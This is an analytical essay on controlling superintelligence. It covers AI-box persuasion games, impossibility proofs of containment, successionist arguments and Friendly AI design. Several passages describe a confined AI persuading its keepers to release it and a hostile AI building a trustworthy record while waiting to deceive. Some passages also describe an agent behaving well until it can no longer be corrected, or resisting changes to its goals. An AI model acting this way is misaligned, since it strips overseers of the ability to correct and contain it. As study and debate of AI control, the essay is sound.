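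Members of SL4, another mailing list about superhuman AI, raised the problem of release in June 2001. Anyone can keep a machine locked up forever, but for the machine to be useful, its keepers also need a way to decide when to let it out. Suppose that the first people to consult it gain a fortune, a mended marriage and a cure for an illness, and that it never asks for its freedom. These grateful visitors will demand more access for themselves and others, and the keepers, their board or their government will probably give way eventually. A good record would be enough to bring this about, without unusual powers of persuasion. A patient machine with hostile aims could build the same record as a friendly one.

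Keepers can choose how much an answer conveys and whether they can check it. Contact is therefore not all or nothing, as it is in the salt analogy, where one grain is fatal. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million different messages, far fewer than a page of text can. If the keepers ask for the factors of a large number, they can check the answer at once by multiplying. If they ask for a new drug, checking it takes years of trials, and the machine may foresee effects that the trials will miss. Isolation sacrifices little on some questions and a great deal on others, including many of the problems that people most want a superintelligence to solve, such as disease and poverty.

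James Rogers, whose message Fabulich was answering, thought people could keep control without isolating the machine. He had seen no convincing argument that controlled growth was infeasible, because an AI "has to obey the same laws of physics and mathematics as everyone else". He proposed hard limits on its resources until people had other safeguards ready. He expected that a constrained AI would be extraordinarily useful even below its potential, and that it could earn enough to start moving people off the Earth before anyone ran an unconstrained one.

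Rogers's limit on computing power aims to keep the AI too weak for contact with it to be dangerous, so it does not depend on blocking contact. For this to work, the people controlling the AI have to know how capable a given amount of computing power could make it. If the AI found a more efficient way to think, it could become more capable on the same hardware.

People who try to control a machine also have to accept a weaker one, while others may not. Vinge made this objection in 1993 to rules built into a machine's mind. He thought any rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less able than machines without them, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous ones. Tymes later reached a similar conclusion from a small difference in cost. Vinge assumed a large difference but gave no measurements.

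In a message of 29 September 2000, Leitl proposed a quarantine for research on programs that evolve by mutating their own machine code. The work would happen at a secure site with no network connection. Disks and other data carriers could enter but never leave, and staff would destroy old hard drives on the spot with thermite. Leitl wanted to keep infectious code off the world's networks, and he wrote that he had not designed the quarantine to contain an AI. He thought that restricting the research would at least be "buying precious time".

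Limiting the number of laboratories can postpone a serious escape without preventing it. If 100 laboratories each have an independent 1% chance of a serious escape in a year, the chance of at least one escape that year is 63%. With ten laboratories it is just under 10%, but over ten years it also reaches 63%. The delay helps a lot if people use it to find something better, but little otherwise.

### The AI-box games

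Fabulich doubted that any of these limits would last because the AI could ask people to relax them. It would plead for a little access, perhaps just a supervised web browser, and he found it hard to imagine a liberal democracy refusing forever. Yudkowsky made the bolder claim that a superhuman mind could take over a human one through a text-only terminal. Some people replied that nothing a machine typed could make them release it, and in 2002 he challenged them to a game.

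Yudkowsky played an AI and his opponent played the gatekeeper who could release it, in a private chat lasting at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky paid him. Nathan Russell played for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July. Rudnick (2019) reports in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* that both let the AI out. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had since played three more games, against people who offered stakes of thousands of dollars, and that he won the first and lost the other two.

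The first two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the minimum time, and Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards. The AI player may promise anything within the story but may not offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI does not count, because he must decide to release it. He may refuse for any reason and may step out of character, but he has to keep talking and may not consult anyone else. If he asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that the AI has provided one, and also decides the result of any test of it.

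The games show that some people who were sure no text could persuade them to open the box were wrong, since they opened it after a conversation with another human being. But the games are a poor guide to how often this would happen, and Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, two wins in two games would fit any true success rate from about 16% to 100% at 95% confidence, and three wins in five would fit any rate from about 15% to 95%. The sample was far from random, since Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and could not imagine giving in.

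Neither player may reveal what happened, so outsiders cannot tell what kind of argument won. A gatekeeper might have let Yudkowsky out because a victory for the AI would draw attention to a real danger, but no keeper of a real AI would face that argument. Yudkowsky defended the secrecy by saying that people who read the winning argument would tell themselves they would have resisted it. He was probably right, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from learning how to resist. Hal Finney, a reader, suggested that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everyone could see how firm he was at the start.

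The rules also differ from real confinement in ways that favour each side. The AI player is only human and has just a few hours, but he faces one person who has sole authority to release him and cannot end the conversation or ask a colleague. A real laboratory could require three people to agree. If each had an independent 50% chance of giving way, the AI would get out 12.5% of the time, though the figure would be higher if an argument that worked on one tended to work on the others. Yudkowsky listed a committee of gatekeepers among the variants that others might try.

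Other people have since played the AI box game. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage describes winning as the AI and considers it much easier than most people assume. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* describes a gatekeeper's loss. Such reports come from volunteers interested in the subject, who have less to write about when the gatekeeper simply keeps refusing, so the reports may overrepresent wins by the AI. Experiments that measure how well AI systems persuade ordinary people are better evidence than any of these games.

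### What the halting problem rules out

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues claim that containment is impossible in principle. They start from Turing's proof in the 1930s that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine correctly, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

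Suppose somebody had written a checker that could predict whether any program will eventually stop. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code. This program runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever, so the checker is wrong either way.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine *containable* if some control strategy prevents it from acting when its program would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. They prove that no general strategy of this kind exists.

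1. Suppose that there is a checker called Harm. Given any program and any input, it always finishes, and it correctly reports whether running the program will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T only calculates, so running it has no effect on the outside world.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something that harms humans.
4. HaltHarm will harm humans if T stops. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches its second instruction and harms nobody.
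5. Harm's verdict on HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T stops. Since this works for every T and every I, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. The checker would then have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, to determine whether HaltHarm is dangerous. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to AI by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run, and that at least one action open to it harms humans.

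The proof is valid, but it rules out only a checker that handles every program, always gives an answer and is always right. People controlling an AI don't need a checker that meets all three conditions. Yampolskiy, who agrees that AI is uncontrollable, notes that the proof applies only to the problem of checking arbitrary programs.

People controlling an AI can check one program without having a method that works for every program. A program that prints a greeting and stops, for example, is plainly harmless. Computer scientists can also prove that some more complicated programs behave as they should, using techniques called formal verification, which engineers have applied to safety-critical work such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that these techniques work only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming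 language and take in the state of the whole world. That may well be true of current techniques, but it is a claim about engineering that the theorem does not support, because simple greeting programs are written in general-purpose languages too.

Alfonseca and colleagues give an example that shows how restricting a problem can make it solvable. Among very simple computers with a given number of internal states, a *busy beaver* is the machine that writes the most symbols before stopping. No program can identify the busy beavers of every size. When they wrote, mathematicians had a five-state champion, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 other five-state machines remained in doubt. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases and proved that the champion could not be beaten. The problem therefore has a complete solution for five states,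 even though it has no general one. Six states may be much harder, because one six-state machine runs for more than 10<sup>36534</sup> steps before it stops.

The keepers can also refuse to run anything they cannot check. Their checker could answer "safe", "harmful" or "don't know", and they could run only the programs it calls safe. The theorem does not prevent such a checker from being right every time it answers "safe". The checker would reject some harmless programs, however, and Alfonseca and colleagues define a control strategy as one that lets every harmless program run. Dropping that requirement removes the impossibility but brings back the problem of the salt mine. A checker that rejects everything is safe but useless, so the value of this approach depends on how much useful work people can prove safe.

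The theorem also does not depend on a gap in intelligence. It applies to the programs on an ordinary phone, and it holds even if the checker is far more intelligent than the program it checks. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs every day without proof that none of them will start a nuclear war, and that people are right to feel safe for practical purposes. They say it is not obvious that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but it rests on what a superintelligence could do and might want, which computability theory does not address.

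### Whether a superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition

Some writers generalise from results of this kind. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, gathers arguments from several fields that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". Sawsan Haider draws a similar conclusion from five limits, including the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Haider defines complete control as full predictability of the AI's actions and total adherence to safety requirements. Employers do not have that kind of control over their employees, nor do drivers over their cars on icy roads.

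Incomplete control can still be worth having, as it was for the principal whose cap rarely failed. But if a single failure could end human history, each use of an imperfect leash would add to the risk, and Yampolskiy's word "fully" would matter much more.

Rudnick makes the strongest claim, that control is logically impossible. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human. To control it, a human would have to limit what it can do, and only someone at least as intelligent could do that. So a human who controlled a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition.

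The argument depends on the third step. Rudnick accepts that this step does not hold for intelligence in general, because the parasitic fungus *Ophiocordyceps* takes over the muscles of ants and makes them bite onto a leaf. He therefore restricts it to superintelligences. He suggests that there may be a threshold beyond which only an equal intelligence can impose limits, but admits that the reason for such a difference is unknown.

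Rudnick supports his claim mainly by comparison with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. A person cannot win a fair game against it, and he regards controlling a superintelligence as a larger game whose only rules are the laws of physics. He grants that a person might beat AlphaZero by taking days over each move while allowing it only minutes, or by using a stronger computer, but he calls these methods cheating. In the larger game they would be legal, since they break no law of physics. The people controlling a machine could likewise give it very little time and hardware, and deny it money, tools and allies. How large a handicap they would need is an open question that the definition of superintelligence does not settle.

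A claim of logical impossibility also fails if there is one conceivable exception. If a superintelligence is running on a laptop with one minute of battery left, a child who has hidden the charger has limited what the machine can do, despite being less intelligent.

Rudnick's argument about consent is stronger. A superintelligence might agree to a limit that humans proposed, but he considers this an insignificant form of control. If the machine obeys only because it agrees, humans cannot stop or redirect it once it disagrees.

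Aguirre makes a more cautious claim. In *Control Inversion*, he defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that such control over a superintelligence is essentially unattainable on the current path. People would be trying to control an opponent that is faster and better at strategy. Even if its aims matched theirs perfectly, the gap in speed and complexity would leave them with little real say. Commercial pressure and competition between developers also weaken whatever safeguards exist. He concludes that the race to build superintelligence is self-defeating, because the winner would not control it for long, if at all.

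He allows that developers might be able to control AI technically if they used formally verified systems and expanded their abilities gradually and with extreme care. This would require an almost complete reversal of current priorities. His conclusion is therefore partly a forecast of how companies and governments will behave, and it could be false if they change their behaviour.

The five properties also need not fail together. A train passenger who understands nothing about engines can still pull the emergency cord, and people might still be able to shut down a system long after they can no longer follow its reasoning. They would still need to understand enough to know when to do so.

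### Agar's grounds for expecting a solution

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that pessimists combine two claims. One is that if a superintelligence formed the goal of exterminating humanity, people could do little to stop it. The other is that progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence with that goal. In Agar's view, Bostrom's stories of clever escapes support the first claim but not the second. He adds that if people could never outplay a superintelligence, Bostrom's advice to delay its arrival would be too weak, and the only effective response would be to abandon AI.

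Agar then distinguishes between two kinds of unsolved problem. In 2015 the best electric car travelled 435 kilometres on one charge, but batteries were steadily improving, so people could expect a 600-kilometre battery without knowing how to build one. But nobody has any reason to expect a live *Tyrannosaurus* from the Cretaceous, since no existing technology is moving towards time travel. He considers the control of superintelligence a problem of the first kind and expects the solution to come from progress in AI itself.

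His reason is that knowledge and agency develop at different rates. Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as a city in New Zealand but could not plan and make a trip there. Agar expected the first machines with goals of their own to be clumsy at pursuing them. If a floor-cleaning robot began ramming people, its makers would notice and rewrite the program. By making many such corrections, they could raise their machines as parents raise children, with the added advantage of being able to edit the code.

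This argument gives a reason to expect friendly machines but no way to control an unfriendly one. Its factual basis has also weakened since 2016, because AI agents can now plan and book a trip to Christchurch. The comparison with batteries depends on a measured trend in the quality people want improved. Engineers could plot the range of electric cars year by year, but Agar cites progress in AI, which makes machines more capable whether or not it makes them easier to control. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), constraints that would hold whatever the agent's ability are an active area of research with "no demonstrated solution at the relevant capability level".

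Agar's best point is that developers will probably get many attempts, because they build these systems in stages. Those attempts help only if early failures are visible and leave people able to respond. People notice at once when a robot rams them, but an agent that understands it will be rewritten for misbehaving has a reason to behave well until its makers can no longer rewrite it.

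## The case for letting the more intelligent decide

In answer to altamira's question, some people say the less intelligent should not be in charge. They are less troubled by losing control because they expect a superintelligence to decide better than people do, or at least better than whoever would otherwise win control.

### Molloy on stupidity

In December 1998, J. R. Molloy posted to the Extropians list as "Zenarchy", from the e-mail address he later used under his own name. He wrote that the real danger lay in "the inability to control ignorance and stupidity" (Zenarchy, 1998). He argued that a superintelligence could not start a war over religion, politics, romance or territory, because such motives "appeal to far less intelligent brains". In his view, those who feared superintelligence were mostly churches, politicians and power brokers, and he considered robots "nicer people than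 politicos".

Much of Molloy's message is a joke, such as his proposal to settle morality by feeding all the world's laws into the machine and taking the average. But he had a serious point, because ignorance does cause a great deal of harm. Doctors bled their patients for centuries because they misunderstood disease. People also do harm knowingly. Fritz Haber, who won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, directed the German army's chlorine attack at Ypres in 1915, and his skill as a chemist made him more useful to the army. Greater intelligence prevents this kind of harm only if it also changes what people want.

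Intelligence also doesn't remove the motive to fight over territory. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a good reason to seize land with iron under it.

Molloy went further in September 2000. Leitl had warned that superhuman AIs would probably extinguish all biological life as a side effect of going about their business. Molloy replied in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* (Molloy, 2000) that this sounded "a bit harsh" but would be worth it if it guaranteed the emergence of something so wonderful. The only sign of wonder he mentioned was the ability to wipe out life in passing, which is weak evidence because a large asteroid has the same ability.

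In 1998 Molloy expected people to enjoy the machines' rule, with no more wars and plenty of time to meditate, but by 2000 he was willing to accept an outcome in which nobody survived. Someone who finds the first prospect attractive has no reason to accept the second. A superintelligence big enough to supply everything people need is also big enough to take everything they have, as Molloy's own e-mail signature warned about government in a quotation attributed to Thomas Jefferson.

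### Yudkowsky's hope and his 30% argument

Yudkowsky had a more careful reason for trusting a superior mind. In a 1998 remark quoted in Molloy's message, he wanted programmers to make an AI look for correct answers instead of giving it a particular set. In February 2000, Fabulich suggested that an AI whose main task was to work out what it ought to do could also settle ethical questions such as informed consent. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Informed consent and the exoself* (Yudkowsky, 2000) that he hoped "the answers are an invariant of reality and can be extracted from it", but that he didn't know whether this was true.

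An invariant is something that stays the same whoever examines it. Any competent mathematician, on Earth or elsewhere, will find that 17 is prime. If ethics is invariant in this way, a superintelligence could discover what is right much as it discovers primes, and programmers who built in their own moral opinions would only add their mistakes.

Three weeks later Yudkowsky gave another argument, which does not require ethics to be like mathematics. A member called sayke had objected to the idea of a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would run the world roughly as a system operator runs a shared computer. In *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2000), Yudkowsky imagined a thousand people who all want to turn themselves into superhuman "Powers". If they fight it out, each has a 0.1% chance of winning. A trusted Sysop might have only a 30% chance of working, which is still 300 times better.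 He thought that maintaining control meant using whichever tool was most likely to work, so he did not see handing power to the Sysop as giving up control.

The 30% for the Sysop was a guess, but the argument would hold even if that guess were much too high. A 3% chance would still be 30 times the chance of winning the fight.

The 0.1% is more doubtful. It is a contestant's chance of winning, but he presumably cares about living well afterwards, and another winner might treat him kindly. If the chance of that is *q*, his overall chance of a good result from the fight is 0.1% plus 99.9% of *q*. The Sysop's advantage disappears when this reaches 30%, which happens when *q* is just under 30%. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works only if a purpose-built mind is more likely to treat people well than a human who has become a Power.

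He thought so because he believed that humans come with instincts about ownership that a designed mind would lack. He told sayke, "I don't trust you. I can't see your source code". But the thousand Powers would be superintelligent too, so people would have to trust the Sysop for its design rather than its intelligence. The argument therefore helps only those who already know how to design a mind with good aims.

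The argument also depends on there being no better option. sayke suggested fleeing into space, mutual deterrence, or a very simple system that would only manage the uploading of minds. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could outrun a Power, that deterrence would fail among Powers, and that the simple system was probably impossible to build. He did not consider a delay, although if people could stop anyone from becoming a Power for a few decades, they might raise the 30% considerably.

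People in the AI industry now make a similar argument. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a man building AI at a large laboratory who told her that he didn't prefer rule by a benevolent AI, but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying. His reasoning depends on his belief that nobody can stop superintelligence from arriving, although he works for one of the companies that could decide not to build it. After only three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo had found such thinking common. People in Silicon Valley now use the word "handoverism" for the idea that humanity will or should hand over control gently and by choice, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: 'Handoverism'*.

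### Sutton on succession

The best-known scientist to defend succession by AI is Richard Sutton, a Canadian pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Andrew Barto. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that humanity will inevitably give way to digital intelligence or to humans augmented by it, and he gave a four-step argument for this.

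1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps, but the first gives less support than it seems to. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries with no common government agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They could restrict one technology without agreeing on how to run the world. Superintelligence would be harder to restrict because its owners could gain far more from it than from a refrigerant, but agreement would still be possible. The fourth step assumes that intelligence reliably turns into power, which is disputed.

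Even if Sutton is right about what will happen, that doesn't mean people should welcome it. People try to put off death even though everyone dies eventually. Sutton welcomes succession because he sees the rise of designed minds as one of the great stages of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He thinks people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he urges people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

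Patel objected that kinship is not enough. He said that the Nazis were human, and that people would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton replied that people's attitudes to change depend on how good they think the present is, and that he thinks it is "pretty bad". Patel answered that a Russian unhappy with the tsar should still have asked what kind of revolution was on offer. Patel did not want to plan the future in detail. He compared AIs to children whose parents leave them free to choose a career but still try to teach them honesty.

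Sutton warned against feeling entitled to control the future because "we are here first". He also said that any change should be voluntary and that nobody should impose it on people. That condition is hard to reconcile with the first step of his argument, that people cannot agree on how to run the world. If they cannot agree on that, they will not all agree to hand it over. Either some of them will have to live under a succession they refused, or their refusal will stop it, in which case humans still have a veto.

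Sutton's argument about the AIs' own interests is stronger. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton, in a 2023 talk, called it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and suggested that some might be more like citizens than tools. He excluded some systems, such as self-driving cars. If an AI has interests, the people controlling it owe it some justification for the leash. But citizens have to obey the law and get no extra votes for being intelligent, so citizenship would give AIs a place in human society without making them its rulers.

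Sutton also thinks that control can create the danger it is meant to prevent. In an interview that IBM published in Japanese, he compared AIs to children, whom parents guide and teach until they become independent, and warned that treating AIs as adversaries may give them strong reason to resist. He may be right about some AIs, but children are born ready to form attachments to the people who raise them, and developers cannot assume the same of AIs.

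Sutton and the early Yudkowsky would disagree about who should rule. Sutton wants decentralised cooperation and opposes centralised control based on fear, while Yudkowsky's Sysop was about as centralised as a government can be. Molloy, who wanted a million gods, was closer to Sutton.

Others now share Sutton's hopes. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", organised by Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes Vox's account of successionists as people who think that AIs could become our moral superiors, and that it would then be wrong to keep them down or even align them with human values. Torres thinks the label obscures a larger group who also want a new species to replace ours, but one made up of transformed versions of themselves.

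*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that contempt for humanity makes our replacement seem less tragic, so such ideas appeal to people who want to feel at ease with it. This may explain why the view spreads, but it does not show that it is false.

### Whether intelligence brings good aims

Leaving moral questions to a superintelligence is safe only if those questions have right answers and the machine would both find them and act on them. In February 2000, Yudkowsky hoped that it would find them. That is no reason to expect it to act on them, because agents with the same knowledge can have different aims, as when a doctor and a poisoner both know which dose will kill.

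The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis is plausible if intelligence means skill at reaching goals, because the same skill usually serves many different goals. A navigation app can find the fastest route to a hospital or to a bank that the driver intends to rob.

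In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, because it judges every option, including a change of goal, by how many paperclips will result, and it would make fewer if it came to want something else. Bostrom pointed out that the same reasoning would keep a friendly machine friendly, since someone who cares about you does not want to stop caring. Greater intelligence would therefore tend to protect whatever aims the machine began with.

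The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build, so developers who train a system to be kind may succeed. But the thesis undermines Molloy's confidence that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be peaceful whatever its makers did.

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) suggests that the danger may be smaller than Bostrom thinks. He argues that an AI with complex goals would have to learn them, and so would have to reason about what they are. It would see especially clearly that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's, and its reasoning could then become ethical. This argument may apply to systems that learn their aims from human examples, but it does not apply to a machine whose goal is simple and settled. Even a machine that sees no sharp line between its goals and those of others might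 still favour its own.

Yudkowsky gave up his early view. In December 2004, in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he told the SL4 list that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences). His parents and others had repeatedly told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought this was false of humans, and still did in 2004. But in arguing against it, he had come to believe in a link between intelligence and goodness, which he then wrongly extended to machines.

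Yudkowsky came to think his earlier view was mistaken. Intelligent people may often behave better because they can work out how their actions affect others and already care about them to some extent, but a machine could understand its effects on people without caring about them. By 2004 he was planning to prevent an AI from turning the solar system into paperclips, and he thought a friendly AI would be harder to build than an unfriendly one. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith finds a fundamental mistrust of nature, and of bare intelligence, in the strand of thought about AI risk that descends from Yudkowsky's writings.

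### Being right and being in charge

A superintelligence that has good aims and knows the right answers may still have no right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund makes this objection to human experts, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Advocates of rule by the wise claim that some political decisions really are better than others, that some people know better than the rest which these are, and that those people should therefore have authority. Estlund accepts the first two claims and rejects the third.

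A patient may refuse an operation even if her surgeon is right that she needs it, and an employer may overrule an engineer who knows more than he does. Estlund thinks political power over people requires a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. A superintelligence could prove its skill at engineering by building bridges that stand. But if it announced that abortion was wrong, or permissible, many people would judge its wisdom by whether they agreed.

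The objection is weaker against a superintelligence that people have chosen to put in charge and can dismiss, because their consent is then an answer to Estlund's question. Estlund also thinks that competence matters, and he defends democracy partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would. If ignoring a machine's advice would cause a famine, people might have the right to ignore it and still be acting very badly.

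The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to the machine's power even if the machine is entirely benevolent. His paper *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that once computers got control, they might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Sparrow replies that we would still be pets, however kind our owners were.

Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to respect the other's interests. A dog with a kind owner may roam the house freely, but only as long as the owner allows it. People under a kind superintelligence would be in the same position, and Sparrow expects that they would try to please it, as dogs do with their owners, in case it stopped being kind.

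Sparrow considers the reply that a friendly AI would interfere only when this served people's interests. He answers that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government has to justify its actions in terms that citizens accept, and citizens who are not convinced must be able to check it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. People would not be free under a superintelligence that nobody could stop, even if it listened to every complaint. A guarantee that it would never want to harm them would not satisfy Sparrow, since it could still do so if it wanted to. Its design would have to make it impossible for it to want to harm them, and he doubts that people could impose that limit.

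Sparrow objects to unchecked power, however intelligent its holder. A superintelligent adviser that people could ignore or switch off would not dominate them. But Sparrow takes from other writers the premise that a superintelligence could defeat every attempt to limit it. No leash would then work, so he concludes that people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. If the premise is wrong, people could use a superintelligence and remain free.

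He admits that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, though the benefits would have to be spectacular. The more people value freedom compared with other goods, the greater those benefits would have to be. A parent whose child has a disease that only the AI can cure may think the cure is worth giving up freedom for.

The republican argument also applies to people's power over AI. If an AI has interests of its own, people dominate it when they can rewrite or delete it at will, however kind they are. Sparrow acknowledges a "profound tension between AI's freedom and our own". Sutton would resolve the tension by giving the AI its freedom, whereas Sparrow would avoid it by not creating the AI.

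### Deferring on facts, means and ends

People can defer to a superintelligence on some questions without letting it rule. Bostrom proposed the principle of epistemic deference in *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* defines it as the view that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. Whether this is good advice depends on the kind of question.

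Suppose a government wants to reduce malaria deaths and is considering a genetic modification that would wipe out a species of mosquito. It has to decide whether the modification would work, which is a question of fact; whether to use it or distribute more bed nets, which is a question of means; and how much damage to wildlife to accept for each life saved, which is a question of ends.

The case for deference is strongest on questions of fact, but the principle is about what the machine believes, and the government hears only what it reports. Suppose that officials judge factual questions correctly 70% of the time and the machine 99% of the time, and that the machine reports its belief if it is honest and the opposite if it is dishonest. The officials then do better to follow it only if they are more than about 70% sure that it is honest. If they were right only 50% of the time on their own,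 they would need to be more than 50% sure, and if they were right 90% of the time, more than about 91%. As in the delegation model, the less they know, the less trust they need before deferring. But a good record may not justify even that much trust, since a hostile machine could build one too while waiting to deceive.

Bostrom argued in 2003 that a superintelligence would be better than people at finding the most effective means to a given aim. But means have side effects, and somebody has to decide how much these matter. Turney's machine, for example, ended a famine by confiscating every farm. It is therefore reasonable to let a machine choose the means if people have ruled out the side effects they could not accept, or have good evidence that the machine also cares about avoiding them. The government might let it choose freely among nets, vaccines and drugs but keep for itself the decision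 whether to eliminate a species.

Deferring to a more intelligent machine about ends can still leave human values as the standard. Bostrom suggested asking a superintelligence to estimate how we would have evaluated an outcome if we had thought about it for a very long time, with better memory and intelligence. That is a question of fact about us, which the machine's skill could help answer. Its answer could also correct some of our moral errors. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* asks readers to imagine the ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence what to do. Many of them would have told it to preserve slavery, and some of today's instructions may look as bad to later generations.

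The other possibility is to let the machine decide what is right and act on it even if no human would ever agree. The computer scientist Ernest Davis opposes this in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), his review of Bostrom's book. In a passage quoted in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 20*, he imagines a superintelligence concluding that it should exterminate humanity and replace us with a worthier species. He thinks people would be entitled to resist even if the true theory of morality required this. He would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that "decides to consider the question for itself".

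The morality of 1700 permitted the slave trade, so choosing a superintelligence that would enforce it shows a strong preference for familiar faults over unknown ones. That preference makes sense if the unknown faults include extermination, which nobody could undo. But such a superintelligence might also prevent anyone from improving on the morality of 1700.

A milder way to use a superior mind on moral questions is to ask its advice. *AI as IA* (2025) contrasts two proposals for such an adviser. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine an expert better informed than any human whose moral judgement we trust, while Lara and Deckers prefer a Socratic partner that prompts users to think more carefully. This partner leaves the decision to the users, but a skilled questioner with its own aims could still lead them to the conclusion it wanted.

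People cannot leave every decision about goals to the machine, because its makers have to give it some goals before it can advise them. Bostrom thought our whole future might depend on which goals they choose. Molloy's 1998 message contains a joke about a man who takes a job doing all his employer's worrying for $150,000 a year, and who is told, when he asks when he will be paid, that this is his first worry.

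## Shared goals, bargains and merger as substitutes for a leash

The makers of a superintelligence have to give it some goals, so they might choose goals that make a leash unnecessary. Yudkowsky was working on this by 2001. Others who thought superintelligence was dangerous and doubted that any leash would hold suggested making peace worth more to it than war, or turning people into minds of the same kind.

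### Friendly AI instead of restraint

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described how to build an AI that would help people and not harm them, however intelligent it became. He ruled out any method that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a method would stop working as the AI improved. He also told designers to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

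Yudkowsky offered this as a safety margin, not as a proven fact. Accountants planning a toll bridge play safe by assuming half the expected traffic, while engineers assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. He wanted AI designers to think like the engineers and plan for an AI that becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours, can hide hostile thoughts and has technology so advanced that it needs nothing from people. An AI that stays friendly under those conditions could probably also run a city's traffic lights, but safely running traffic lights would not guarantee that an AI stays friendly under those conditions.

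He thought that adding one restraint after another addresses the problem too late. The restraints matter only once the AI wants to do something its makers would forbid, and by then, he wrote, "you've already lost." He also thought people were wrong to fear that an AI would resent its restraints. Humans resent their masters because their ancestors competed for status in tribes, and an AI would have no such instinct unless somebody built it in.

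Yudkowsky proposed "unity of will" instead of restraint. Someone who decides to cross a street knows why he wants to reach the other side, so he doesn't pave the street over or spend the rest of his life crossing it. If he were only following orders to cross, he might misread them, by accident or on purpose. Yudkowsky wanted to give the AI whatever produces human wishes, so that it would form the same wishes. Geoffrey Hinton's later proposal to give AI something like a maternal instinct has a similar aim.

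In Yudkowsky's design, the AI values only friendliness for its own sake. It values everything else only as far as it expects it to serve friendliness. If programmers make self-improvement a separate goal, the AI may pursue it at people's expense. An AI that wants to improve only so that it can help people more will stop once it learns that the next improvement would hurt them.

The AI would treat what its programmers tell it as evidence. In Yudkowsky's example, it initially assigns a 10% probability to the claim that curiosity leads to discoveries. It expects the programmers to make this claim 90% of the time if it is true, but only 0.01% of the time if it is false. When they make it, the AI's confidence rises to 99.9%, and it becomes curious because it now expects curiosity to be useful.

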